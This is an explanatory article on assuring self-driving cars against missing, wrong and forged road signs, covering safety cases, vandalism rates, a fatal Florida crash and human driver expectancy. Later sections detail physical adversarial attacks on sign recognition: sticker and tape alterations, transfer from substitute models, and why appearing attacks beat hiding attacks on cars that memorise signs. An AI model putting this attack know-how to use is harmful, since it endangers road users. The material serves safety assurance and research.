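# Assuring self-driving cars against misleading and falsified road environments

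## How self-driving cars depend on road cues, and how their safety is argued

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a supervising human. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers, brakes or warns while a person remains responsible for the driving. Both depend on cues. A cue is anything in the environment that a driver or a system takes as evidence about the road or its rules, such as a sign, a traffic light, a painted line, a laser echo or a satellite position fix. A false cue is missing, wrong or forged, whether by accident or on purpose.

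SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 automates steering or speed and Level 2 automates both, but both levels count as driver assistance because the human has to keep watching. An automated driving system (ADS) begins at Level 3, where the system drives under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the human may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no human fallback within its set conditions. A Level 5 system would be able to drive without such limits.

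Engineers call those limits the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) treats the domain as a set of assumptions about when, where and under what conditions a system will work, which its developers must write down and check. The level of detail matters. In one of the guidance's examples, the domain of an office robot lists "doors" without mentioning that some are translucent, and so leaves out the doors that a laser sensor may fail to detect. An ODD that lists "junctions with stop signs" without describing the condition of the signs has a similar gap.

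### One approach to a stop sign

One example of a car relying on road cues is a robotaxi approaching a four-way junction with a stop sign at each entry. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has publicly described most of the steps involved. *Stop sign detection and response* (Silver, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent, covers the stop sign, though the cars now in service may work differently from the patented design.

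Waymo maps each new area in detail in advance, including lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks, and the car carries the map on board. Because satellite signals can weaken, the system finds the car's position by matching live sensor data against this map. This relies on the street still looking much as it did when it was surveyed, and on the match being correct. A car that places itself one street over will look up the rules for the wrong junction. Waymo (2020) describes a check that compares sensor data with the map to detect road changes.

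The sensors then detect the junction. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* reports that the company's fifth-generation cameras can identify a stop sign more than 500 metres away. Lidar, which times the echoes of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture, reaches about 300 metres. Radar adds the distance and speed of moving objects and works well in rain and fog. Cameras do most of the reading of road cues because they capture colour and other visual features well, while lidar supplies shape and depth. Relying on any of these sensors means assuming that the light or echoes come from real objects located where they appear to be.

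The next step is sign recognition, in which a neural network trained on many example images searches the camera picture for signs. This step assumes that real stop signs resemble the training examples and that other things don't. An adversarial example breaks this assumption. It is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, often while a human still reads it correctly.

In the patent, the computer compares a detected sign's position, apparent size and angle with the map. If they agree, it treats the sign as permanent and looks up which lanes the sign governs. If the map shows no sign there, the computer considers how high the sign stands, how large it is, how far it is from the lane, whether a person or a school bus is next to it, and whether it is the right way up. An upside-down stop sign is probably held by a crossing guard who isn't using it. Silver and his co-inventors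 relate the thresholds to what a human driver would notice and obey. This step therefore assumes that signs with legal force, and only those, stand where such signs normally stand.

The patent also allows the car to respond to a mapped stop sign when the sensors have detected none, so hiding or removing a mapped sign would not by itself make the car drive through the junction without stopping. However, the map becomes one more cue that can be wrong, and it does not protect against the loss of a sign that the city put up after the survey.

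At the stop line, the ADS has to predict what everyone else will do. Under the rules for a four-way stop, the car in the patent waits for a vehicle that stopped before it and for a pedestrian on the crosswalk. Its predictions assume that other drivers face the signs shown on the map and obey them. If the sign on the cross street has fallen down, a driver there may reasonably believe that he has priority, and the robotaxi will wrongly predict what he does even though its own sign is intact.

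Last, the planner turns all this into a path and a speed, assuming that the things it is waiting for are really traffic. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) reports a flaw at this step in Apollo, an open driving-software platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Better sign recognition would not have prevented the flaw, which lies in how Apollo's planner keeps a watch list of road users who reached the junction first. Objects that were not waiting to cross could get onto the list and keep the car at the line permanently.

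### Why tests and safety cases concern different cars

Most road tests of attacks on signs have used cars with driver assistance, because researchers can buy or rent them, whereas robotaxis belong to the companies that run them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use camera-based sign recognition. Researchers can drive such a car past an altered sign and check whether the dashboard shows the sign. The software is closed, so the dashboard is usually all they can observe. Evidence is thin even for ordinary cars. Wang and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tried sticker or poster attacks on a commercial system, each on a single vehicle model, and their own study covered four.

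Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, mostly concern the ADS. With driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is supposed to catch what the system misses. Without that person, the developer has to show that the system itself is good enough. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the older standards for faults and functional shortcomings are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), international regulation already requires a safety argumentation before an automated vehicle receives type approval. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, credit Uber's former self-driving unit with the first safety case for self-driving cars and name Aurora and Waymo among those that followed. The trucking company Gatik bases its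 safety case on the UL 4600 standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

Results from cars with a human driver may therefore not apply to robotaxis, or the reverse. If a stop sign fails to appear on a dashboard, that does not show that a car would run the junction. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that an error in one AI component need not change what the vehicle does. The simulations in *SoK* (2022) support this for stop signs, largely because driving software tracks objects over time instead of relying on each video frame alone. A robotaxi may also have lidar and a detailed map to fall back on, but it has no driver to notice a sign that the software missed.

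### What a safety case contains

Wagner and Carlan trace safety cases to British rules from the 1980s on major hazards in the chemical industry, which required sites to argue in writing that their risks were under control. UL 4600 defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Edge Case Research (2020), a safety consultancy, explains that the claim answers "What does safe mean?", the argument answers "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence answers "Where's the data?"

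In a much simplified safety case for the junction, the top claim might be that the ADS crosses stop-controlled junctions in its ODD with acceptable risk. Developers divide this into smaller claims: the system finds the stop signs, works out which ones apply to it, stops at the line, and gives way correctly. They keep dividing until evidence, such as a detection rate from a test track or simulation results, can support each claim directly.

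Assumptions are the fourth part, and they are easy to overlook. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains that they have their own boxes in the graphical notation many safety engineers use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that claims and evidence hold only in a stated context. A detection rate from a test track covers only signs that were present and genuine. To use that rate as evidence about a public road, the argument must also assume that the sign there is present and correct. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A false sign makes the assumption about the sign untrue, so the safety case is still valid but no longer sound.

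A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on the premise. Let *m* be the chance that the ADS fails to stop at a sign that is present and correct, *q* the share of junctions where the sign is false, and *f* the chance that the ADS fails to make a required stop at one of those. The overall chance of a missed stop is then

P = (1 − q) × m + q × f

A track test with good signs measures only *m*. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is one in a million, *q* is one in ten thousand and *f* is one half. Then P is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the figure from the track. A perfect detector would reduce *m* to zero but lower P only to about 50 in a million.

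Developers could exclude false signs from the ODD, but that would move the problem into a part of the safety argument where it is harder to solve. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top claim into operation inside the defined context and operation outside it, and for the second part they want assurance that the system recognises the boundary. A car at a junction where a sign has been stolen has little to indicate that it has crossed that boundary, because the road, weather and speed all still match the ODD. It therefore seems better to keep false signs inside the ODD and supply evidence about *f*.

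This gap is recognised in safety guidance. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out aspects of the wider context that a safety argument may have to make assumptions about. Koopman's *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) lists two open questions for autonomous systems: who or what prevents intentional abuse, and who or what copes when the vehicle leaves its specified environment. UL 4600 includes physical attacks in its scope, according to the summary from Underwriters Laboratories.

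Part of the answer is to keep checking assumptions after launch. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) includes in-service monitoring for this purpose, and Wagner and Carlan attach to each claim an indicator, which is an ongoing measurement meant to show when the claim may be false. But a car that overlooks a hidden sign doesn't record that it missed one, so the error has to be found another way, perhaps through the map, another vehicle or a complaint.

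### Four kinds of false cue

Some cues are missing or worn. Waymo (2023) describes changing lanes for roadworks that lacked the proper signs, and faded lane lines are common.

Other cues are official and legible but wrong by mistake. For example, a road crew finishes its work and leaves a temporary speed limit sign up, or the stored map still shows a stop sign that the city has moved.

A third kind is real but out of place, such as a picture of a stop sign on a poster, which is accurate but has no legal force there. Waymo (2021) describes a stop sign in an advertisement on the back of a bus and another reflected in a shop window, and explains that lidar can help the system determine that neither is an actual sign. Clothing causes the same problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions that many vendors sell T-shirts printed with speed-limit signs.

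The last kind is forged to deceive. Researchers distinguish a hiding attack, which makes a system miss a real sign or object, from an appearing attack, which makes it report one that is not there. Spoofing is the broader term for making a sensor or receiver accept a forged signal or object as real.

These kinds differ in origin, but the car often cannot tell them apart. A stop sign blown down by a storm leaves the same empty corner as one pulled down by a vandal, and the car should respond in the same way. The safety case still has to treat them differently, because *q* is meaningful for storms, where a developer can count fallen signs per thousand junctions and expect roughly the same rate next year.

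### Random faults and attackers

Wagner and Carlan's framework uses fault trees, diagrams of how causes combine into a hazard, with an expected frequency for each cause. An attack has no such frequency, and Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that the framework does not yet cover security. Random faults can occur at any junction at any hour, mostly where they do no harm. An attacker can choose a junction with a blind corner and an hour when children cross, so that *q* is 1 at that spot whatever the city-wide average may be. An attacker can also choose which components to target. Two sensors that each fail once in a thousand times fail together once in a million if their faults are independent, but a cue prepared to mislead both removes that independence. A low average error rate doesn't give much protection either. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that for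 security the frequency of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. The same paper cites an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error rate was below one in a hundred million. The weakest component may also not be software, since, as the paper notes, knocking a stop sign over is much easier than altering it subtly and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

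## How human drivers cope with missing and misleading signs

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a white Camaro drove into a rural crossroads in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping, and a lorry on the other road struck it from the side. The crash killed all three people in the car, 18-year-olds Kevin Farr, Brian Hernandez and Randall White. Later that night investigators found the stop sign for the Camaro's approach lying on the ground nearby. In the appeal judgment, *Miller v. State*, Judge Davis (2001) also mentions a warning sign, a tenth of a mile before the junction, that had one bolt missing and another partly unscrewed.

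Suspicion fell on three housemates, Thomas Miller, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie, who admitted stealing about 20 road signs in the area but denied touching this one. In May 1997 a jury convicted all three of manslaughter and grand theft. The Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997) described the case as probably the first of its kind in America. The trial judge sentenced each to thirty years, suspended after fifteen. According to The Spokesman-Review, he told Cole that he didn't believe for a minute that the three had meant to kill anyone.

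On 28 February 2001, Davis ordered a new trial on the manslaughter charges, calling it an "extremely close case". One of the three appeal judges would have acquitted Miller of those charges outright. No direct evidence connected the housemates with the fallen sign. Trial testimony indicated that it was still standing the day before the crash, but the housemates said they had stolen the other signs on a Friday some days earlier. A friend's remark suggested that the thefts happened the day before the crash: "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain" of this, and invited them to judge Miller's honesty by his eye movements.

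That trial never took place, because prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges on 21 May 2001, according to the National Registry of Exonerations, which documents overturned convictions in the United States. The registry also lists other explanations for the fallen sign. One driver testified that he saw a lorry backing towards it the day before the crash and found it on the ground when he came back from lunch. Later witnesses said it had been down for days. Nobody has established who or what knocked it over, but the cause made no difference to the driver of the Camaro, since the sign was down either way.

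At least 11 trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times, but none had reported it. Other drivers had crossed the same junction safely, and a lawyer from the public defender's office, which represented Cole and Baillie, argued that this made it doubtful whether the missing sign had caused the deaths. Davis left that question to the jury. A missing sign misleads some drivers and not others, so in comparisons with machines, the human value of *f*, the chance of failing to make a required stop when the sign is false, lies between zero and one.

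### Tampering as a crime

The Florida prosecution failed because of its evidence and the way the trial was conducted. Davis did not reject the idea that removing a stop sign could amount to manslaughter, and held that there was just enough evidence for the charge to go to a jury.

Some states have passed laws that specifically address deaths caused by sign tampering. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for Sign Vandalism* (1986) reprints a 1976 Wisconsin law that allowed a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, if damaging or removing a sign caused a death. Harris's *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (1992) quotes the Iowa law then in force, which applied to anyone who wilfully and without authority "alters, defaces, injures, knocks down or removes" an official traffic control device. The maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine and a year in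 jail.

Iowa's wording depends on what someone does to the sign, whether or not a driver later misreads it. A sticker that misled only a camera would therefore seem to count as altering or defacing the sign. Putting up a counterfeit sign, or projecting one onto a wall, leaves the official signs untouched, so it would have to fall under some other offence.

Enforcement was weak. What Harris believed was the first prosecution under Iowa's revised law, against an organisation holding about 40 stolen signs, ended in a plea bargain for a $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The judge later suspended the fine. Wisconsin combined its stricter law with a publicity campaign and reported 57 percent less sign vandalism, but when Iowa copied the campaign, Harris found no appreciable reduction in costs. ADS developers can't assume that the threat of prosecution keeps signs in place.

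### How often signs are damaged or missing

The largest count comes from Utah, where a vehicle with cameras and lidar recorded over 97,000 signs along more than 6,000 miles of state routes and interstates in 2012. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) reports that almost 7 percent of the signs had some damage, which an operator identified from the daytime images. About 1,500 signs, or 1.5 percent, had damage that the researchers classed as deliberate, such as gunshots, paint or stickers. The rate of deliberate damage was 2.15 percent in rural areas and 0.88 percent in towns. Turn and curve warnings made up about 30 percent of the vandalised signs, and stop and yield signs about 2 percent.

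The survey covered one state's main roads at a single point in time, so it gives no yearly rate. It probably missed most stolen signs, because operators can't mark a sign that isn't there, but a stop sign with one bullet hole counts as vandalised even though any driver can read it. The result also depends heavily on how closely people look and what they count. Researchers who recorded 1,716 signs on Utah's state-run roads in 2011 judged 28 percent to be so damaged that their legibility was in question.

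A much higher figure circulates in Iowa. Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) reports that "it is believed" that vandals damage one sign in ten each year, but cites no study. A shorter version from the university presents the figure as fact. The Federal Highway Administration's 1986 manual gives the same ratio as a national estimate, and its reference for the ratio reads "unpublished, undated". The Iowa figure may well come from that estimate, in which case it is about forty years old or more and nobody can check how it was made.

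The manual gives a better-documented figure from the US Forest Service, which was responsible for 396,000 road and campground signs. In 1978 the service found about 24,000 of them vandalised beyond repair, or 6 percent in a year. But the count is old, and forest roads are an unusual setting.

Harris collected reports of 3,653 incidents of sign vandalism in five Iowa counties between autumn 1983 and 1987. Stop signs accounted for 710 of them, more than any other type. Broken signs made up 38 percent of the incidents and stolen signs 34 percent, and 2 percent involved paint. Most of these incidents would leave a driver with no usable sign. In a 1985 survey of 506 Iowa students for the same project, one in five said they had been in a group that took a sign.

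More recent figures tend to count replacements. *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety*, from the Wyoming Department of Transportation, lists 476 signs due for replacement in part of north-west Wyoming in 2024, of which 53 were vandalised or destroyed and 55 were missing. These counts can't be turned into a rate either without the number of signs standing in the area.

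A safety case needs something that none of these sources measured, namely the share of signs that are missing or unreadable at any given moment. It depends on how quickly crews replace them:

share missing = yearly rate of loss × average days until replacement ÷ 365

If 6 percent of signs vanished each year and crews took three days to replace each one, about 5 signs in 10,000 would be missing at any time. If replacement took thirty days, about 5 in 1,000 would be missing. The illustration in the previous section used 1 in 10,000 for *q*, the share of junctions with a false sign. That looks optimistic for a place with slow repairs. A developer could get a better local figure from a city's repair records, provided that people report missing signs.

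Records of the resulting crashes are even less complete. In 1981 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, asked states about fatal accidents directly attributed to sign vandalism. According to the manual, only seven jurisdictions answered, reporting 14 such accidents in five years, and the rest had no information. The true number could be far higher. Ten of the 13 crashes that the manual lists as examples involved a stop sign, and in nine of those the sign was missing or stolen.

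### What drivers use besides the sign

Drivers miss many signs that are in plain view. In Swedish experiments published in 1966, five people asked to record signs during a 105-mile drive noted about 90 percent of them. Ordinary drivers did much worse: of about 1,000 who had passed one of five signs, an average of 47 percent had noticed it, and the share was higher for signs with more urgent information. In a later study, more than 5,000 drivers were stopped after passing a sign on a Swedish highway. Overall, about half at most had noticed it, though the share ranged from about 25 percent for the least noticed signs to between 60 and 75 percent for the most noticed.

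These figures probably understate how much drivers take in, because someone can see a sign, act on it and forget it before a researcher asks. Drivers quickly forget larger things too. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, a study of crashes at junctions, cites earlier research in which drivers recalled on average five of the eight vehicles around them. Even so, ordinary traffic would be impossible if drivers depended on reading every sign and missed anywhere near half of them.

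Human drivers can cope because most signs confirm what the road already suggests. Traffic engineers call this driver expectancy. According to the Federal Highway Administration's manual, drivers have learned from practice to expect enough warning before a hazard or a necessary manoeuvre. A tight row of parked cars suggests a low speed without any sign, and a wide road with a painted centre line suggests priority over a narrow side street. IN-SAFETY (2007), a European research project, called for designers to use these expectations deliberately, and described a "self-explanatory" road as one that guides drivers intuitively and protects them from errors.

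Drivers can also use other people's behaviour to infer who has priority when a sign is missing. For example, the car ahead may brake at a crossroads, or vehicles on the other road may keep coming without slowing. Drivers who use the road regularly also remember that there used to be a stop sign. A driver who is unsure can slow down, which gives more time to look and makes any collision less severe. Slowing down also helps at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power, a situation that has caused trouble for robotaxis in service.

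All of these aids can be absent at once. At a quiet rural crossroads near midnight, there may be no car ahead to copy, and a driver new to the area has no memory of the place. He may have no doubts either, since the road appears to run straight on and he sees no reason to slow down. The manual warns that vandalism can create "motorist traps" in this way. The driver is misled because he expects a warning and treats the lack of one as evidence that the way is clear.

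A missing sign can also change where people look. Earlier work in the simulator used for *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* found that drivers paid more attention at a stop sign than at a give-way sign to the side a vehicle was coming from. If so, when a stop sign is missing, drivers lose a prompt to look for traffic as well as the instruction to stop. Their only protection is then to brake late for something they happen to notice.

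### Broken bridges and altered images

Navigation apps give drivers another cue, one that seems authoritative but may be out of date. In September 2022 Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed years before. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across it and that residents had told the company about the collapse. In November 2024 three men died near Bareilly in northern India when their car went off a damaged bridge. Press reports said they had also been following a navigation app.

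In both places the app was one of several failures, because reports also described missing barriers. An unlit gap in the road is hard to see at night until it is very close, and a route on the screen and the absence of a barrier both give a driver reason to keep going. These deaths resemble the Florida crash more than a trick on human vision. The drivers acted on a reasonable expectation that the road continued where the usual warnings were missing, and none of them mistook water for tarmac in good light.

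Researchers have also tested whether adversarial examples affect people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed volunteers altered photographs for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled pattern that cut short further visual processing. The volunteers then chose between two categories, such as cat or dog. Alterations designed to mislead several computer models also shifted the volunteers' answers towards the wrong category.

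At 50 km/h, a car travels about 90 centimetres in the experiment's 65 milliseconds, but a driver who first sees a sign from 100 metres away has about seven seconds before reaching it. The driver may look elsewhere for most of that time, but can look at the sign again. The results therefore apply more to a single hurried glance than to an ordinary approach to a junction.

In later work by an overlapping group, published in 2023, people had longer to look. They saw pairs of altered pictures and were asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. They picked the picture altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the changes were very faint. So the influence does not disappear entirely when people have more time. But a slight preference in a forced choice between two pictures is a much weaker effect than reading a stop sign as a speed limit,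 and participants could not answer that neither picture contained a cat.

### "A human would have been fooled too"

When a false cue misleads an automated car, its developer may argue that a human would have been fooled too. This argument is strong when a sign is missing, as the Florida crash and the manual's list of stop-sign accidents show. It is strongest for a driver new to the area, at night, on a road that seems to have priority. But an ADS may have information that this driver lacks. If its stored map still contains the sign, as in the Waymo patent described earlier, the fair comparison is with a local driver who remembers it. The argument is stronger if the city put the sign up after the last survey, because the map would not contain it.

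Human drivers also obey well-made forgeries. A driver who meets a regulation-sized stop sign standing upright at a plausible junction has no practical way to learn that the highway authority never put it there, and should stop anyway. The same applies to a temporary speed limit sign left behind by a road crew. Drivers begin to reject a sign when it conflicts with everything around it. Few would accelerate to 100 km/h on a street of parked cars because a sign allowed it. An ADS will reject such a sign only if its developers have built in a comparable check.

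The reply mostly fails for signs that are real but out of place. People see that a stop sign on a T-shirt or in a bus advertisement has nothing to do with them, usually without noticing that they have made a decision. The reply also fails for adversarial stickers, at least those that leave the sign legible to people. The laboratory results on altered photographs show that human and machine vision share some weaknesses, but they don't show that drivers misread signs on the road. Establishing that would take an experiment with real signs at normal viewing distances.

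People have no lidar to deceive, so a forged sensor signal should be judged against what an attentive person would have seen through the windscreen. If that person would have seen the object the car missed, or seen that the object it reported wasn't there, only the car has failed. A forged satellite position can also mislead a human driver through a navigation app, but the driver can still correct the error by looking at the road ahead, except where darkness and missing barriers prevent this.

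Showing that some human driver would have made the same mistake doesn't establish how many would have. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass a junction before a crew replaces its stop sign. If 5 percent of human drivers fail to stop or slow down enough, there are 50 dangerous crossings. If the vehicles all run the same software and it fails every time, there are 1,000, even though some human would have made the same mistake in each case. Regulators avoid part of this problem by comparing an ADS with a competent and careful driver rather than with any driver.

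The human figure also varies with the hour, the weather and the driver, so human errors at one junction are scattered. Copies of the same software tend to repeat the same error under the same conditions, but a fleet could correct it faster. If its cars are built to detect missing signs, the operator can pass one car's finding to all the others within minutes. In Florida, by contrast, at least 11 people noticed the sign on the ground and none of them reported it.

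## Altered stop and speed-limit signs, from the laboratory to cars on sale

For about ten years, researchers have been altering road signs so that people still read them correctly but software does not. In the best-known early experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers, made to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. They had chosen a wrong label for the sign, and their image classifier gave it that label in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of the video frames they filmed while driving towards it.

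The attack was on classifiers that the researchers had built and trained themselves, not on self-driving cars, as press coverage often suggested. The researchers used full knowledge of the classifiers' internals to design the stickers. A classifier also has an easier task than a car's software, because it labels a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute that followed, in which Lu and colleagues reported that the sticker attacks did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and later extended their method to a detector.

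*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests of altered speed-limit signs on two production cars, a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both with a Mobileye camera. The researchers started with four stickers that had misled their own webcam classifier, then removed them one by one until a single short strip of tape was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. An early version of Tesla's cruise control could adopt the detected limit when the driver double-tapped a lever, and with that feature on, the car began to accelerate.

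MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, but according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The researchers told The Register (2020) that an ordinary driver would probably notice and brake too, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company saw no serious risk to motorists. The cars were also out of date, since Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016 (CBS News), and the tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera in what McAfee called very limited testing. Still, stickers designed on a home-made classifier had worked almost at once on a closed commercial product, and it was unclear how many other products would fail in the same way.

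### Why a small pattern can change the answer

A classifier treats an image as a long list of numbers and computes a score for each type of sign. The highest score wins. For small changes to the image, the gap between two scores, say "stop" and "speed limit", changes by roughly a weighted sum:

change in gap ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N

Here each *d* is the change in one number and each *w* is how sensitive the gap is to that number. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. Suppose every *w* has size 0.01 and every number changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the changes go up or down at random, most of their contributions cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.02. If someone matches the sign of each change to the sign of its *w*, the contributions all add up and the gap moves by about 4.9, more than 200 times as far.

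This is why a classifier can tolerate dirt and random damage but fail on a deliberate change of the same size. McAfee's classifier, for example, still gave the right answer when the researchers placed the stickers at random.

A camera can't pick up changes as faint as those in the example. Physical attacks therefore make large changes in a small area, but they depend on the same addition. They also have to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. Eykholt and colleagues searched for one pattern that worked on average across many photographs and simulated views. Such a pattern may still fail at some distances, and those distances matter a great deal in a moving car.

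The search requires the sensitivities, which an outsider can't read from a closed commercial system. Instead, the outsider usually designs the pattern on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is hard to predict. The weighted sum only approximates a real network, and Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial changes work.

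### Twelve altered signs and four cars

Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of whether altered signs that fool laboratory systems also fool cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they had not tested. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed-limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both, giving five pairings of car and sign type.

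Wang's team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2, from Eykholt's group, and the attacks published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from those groups. They designed each attack on each of two substitute detectors, once for a stop sign and once for a 25 mph sign, which produced twelve altered signs. They tested six patterns for each of the five pairings, or 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

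The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect even an unaltered one, and the driver approached at 5 mph, the building's speed limit. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning at any time before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed-limit sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

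The attack succeeded in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and failed in all three for the other 28. Both successes were against Car 2's stop-sign recognition, while every attack on the same car's speed-limit recognition failed. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the transfer tests that the attacks' inventors had published.

| Attack | Published transfer rate between research models | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
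|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published success rates did not predict the results on the cars. The attack with the best published record failed on every car, although Jia's group had reported success against one unnamed commercial model. Poor reproduction does not obviously explain the failure, because the rebuilt attack scored 98.7 percent on the research model it was designed for, compared with 98.8 percent for the original.

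Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why Car 2's stop-sign function was so weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that long development cycles keep older models in production, but they could not check either explanation.

The 6.67 percent figure can mislead because it is an average over combinations, and an attacker doesn't have to pick one at random. Testing all the signs took a little over two hours per car, so someone who wanted to fool Car 2 could rent one and find a working pattern in an afternoon. The average is more relevant to an attacker who wants to affect any car that comes along, and these attacks work poorly for that purpose.

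Three runs are also very few. Three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 60 percent. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, since each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. Their argument is convincing for attacks that came nowhere near working, but a dashboard doesn't show how close an attack came. The claim that the results can represent at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is weaker still. The researchers got that share by counting every car sold by all five brands, including the brand they did not test, as if each brand used one system in all its models.

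### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found a design feature they named spatial memorization. A car with this feature keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the place where the sign applies. To test for this, they parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds before driving on. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, but Car 1 had lost it after 20 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after the last detection.

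When a car stores the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder and making a false one appear becomes easier. One correct detection is enough to store a real sign, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an attack succeeds in each video frame with probability *s*, the frames are independent, there are *n* of them, and a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Then

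chance that hiding succeeds = sⁿ

chance that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With *s* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, a hiding attack succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and an appearing attack almost always succeeds. Even an appearing attack that works in only one frame out of ten succeeds in about 88 percent of approaches.

Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, both chances would be 90 percent. The true figure for hiding is between 12 and 90 percent, depending on how much the view changes during the approach.

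Wang and colleagues therefore work with stretches of road instead of single frames. They divide the distance *d* at which the car can normally detect the sign into *r* stretches and measure the attack's success rate *f* in each. If *v* is the car's speed and *t* the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign, the car has *d*/(*vt*) opportunities to do so. Their two measures, called SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, are

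SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × f_rᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − f_r)ᵏ

where k = d/(rvt) is the number of opportunities in each stretch.

On the model it was designed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 30 metres away, but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8 percent. With these rates and a speed of 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 percent for a memorising time of one second and about 2 percent for half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over a range of speeds and memorising times and got 6.6 percent. By the same calculation, Jia's attack drops from 47.5 to 5.2 percent and Zhao's from 87.1 to 45.1 percent. On six other research models, which the attacks were not designed for, the three attacks' average falls from 39.1 to 12.6 percent.

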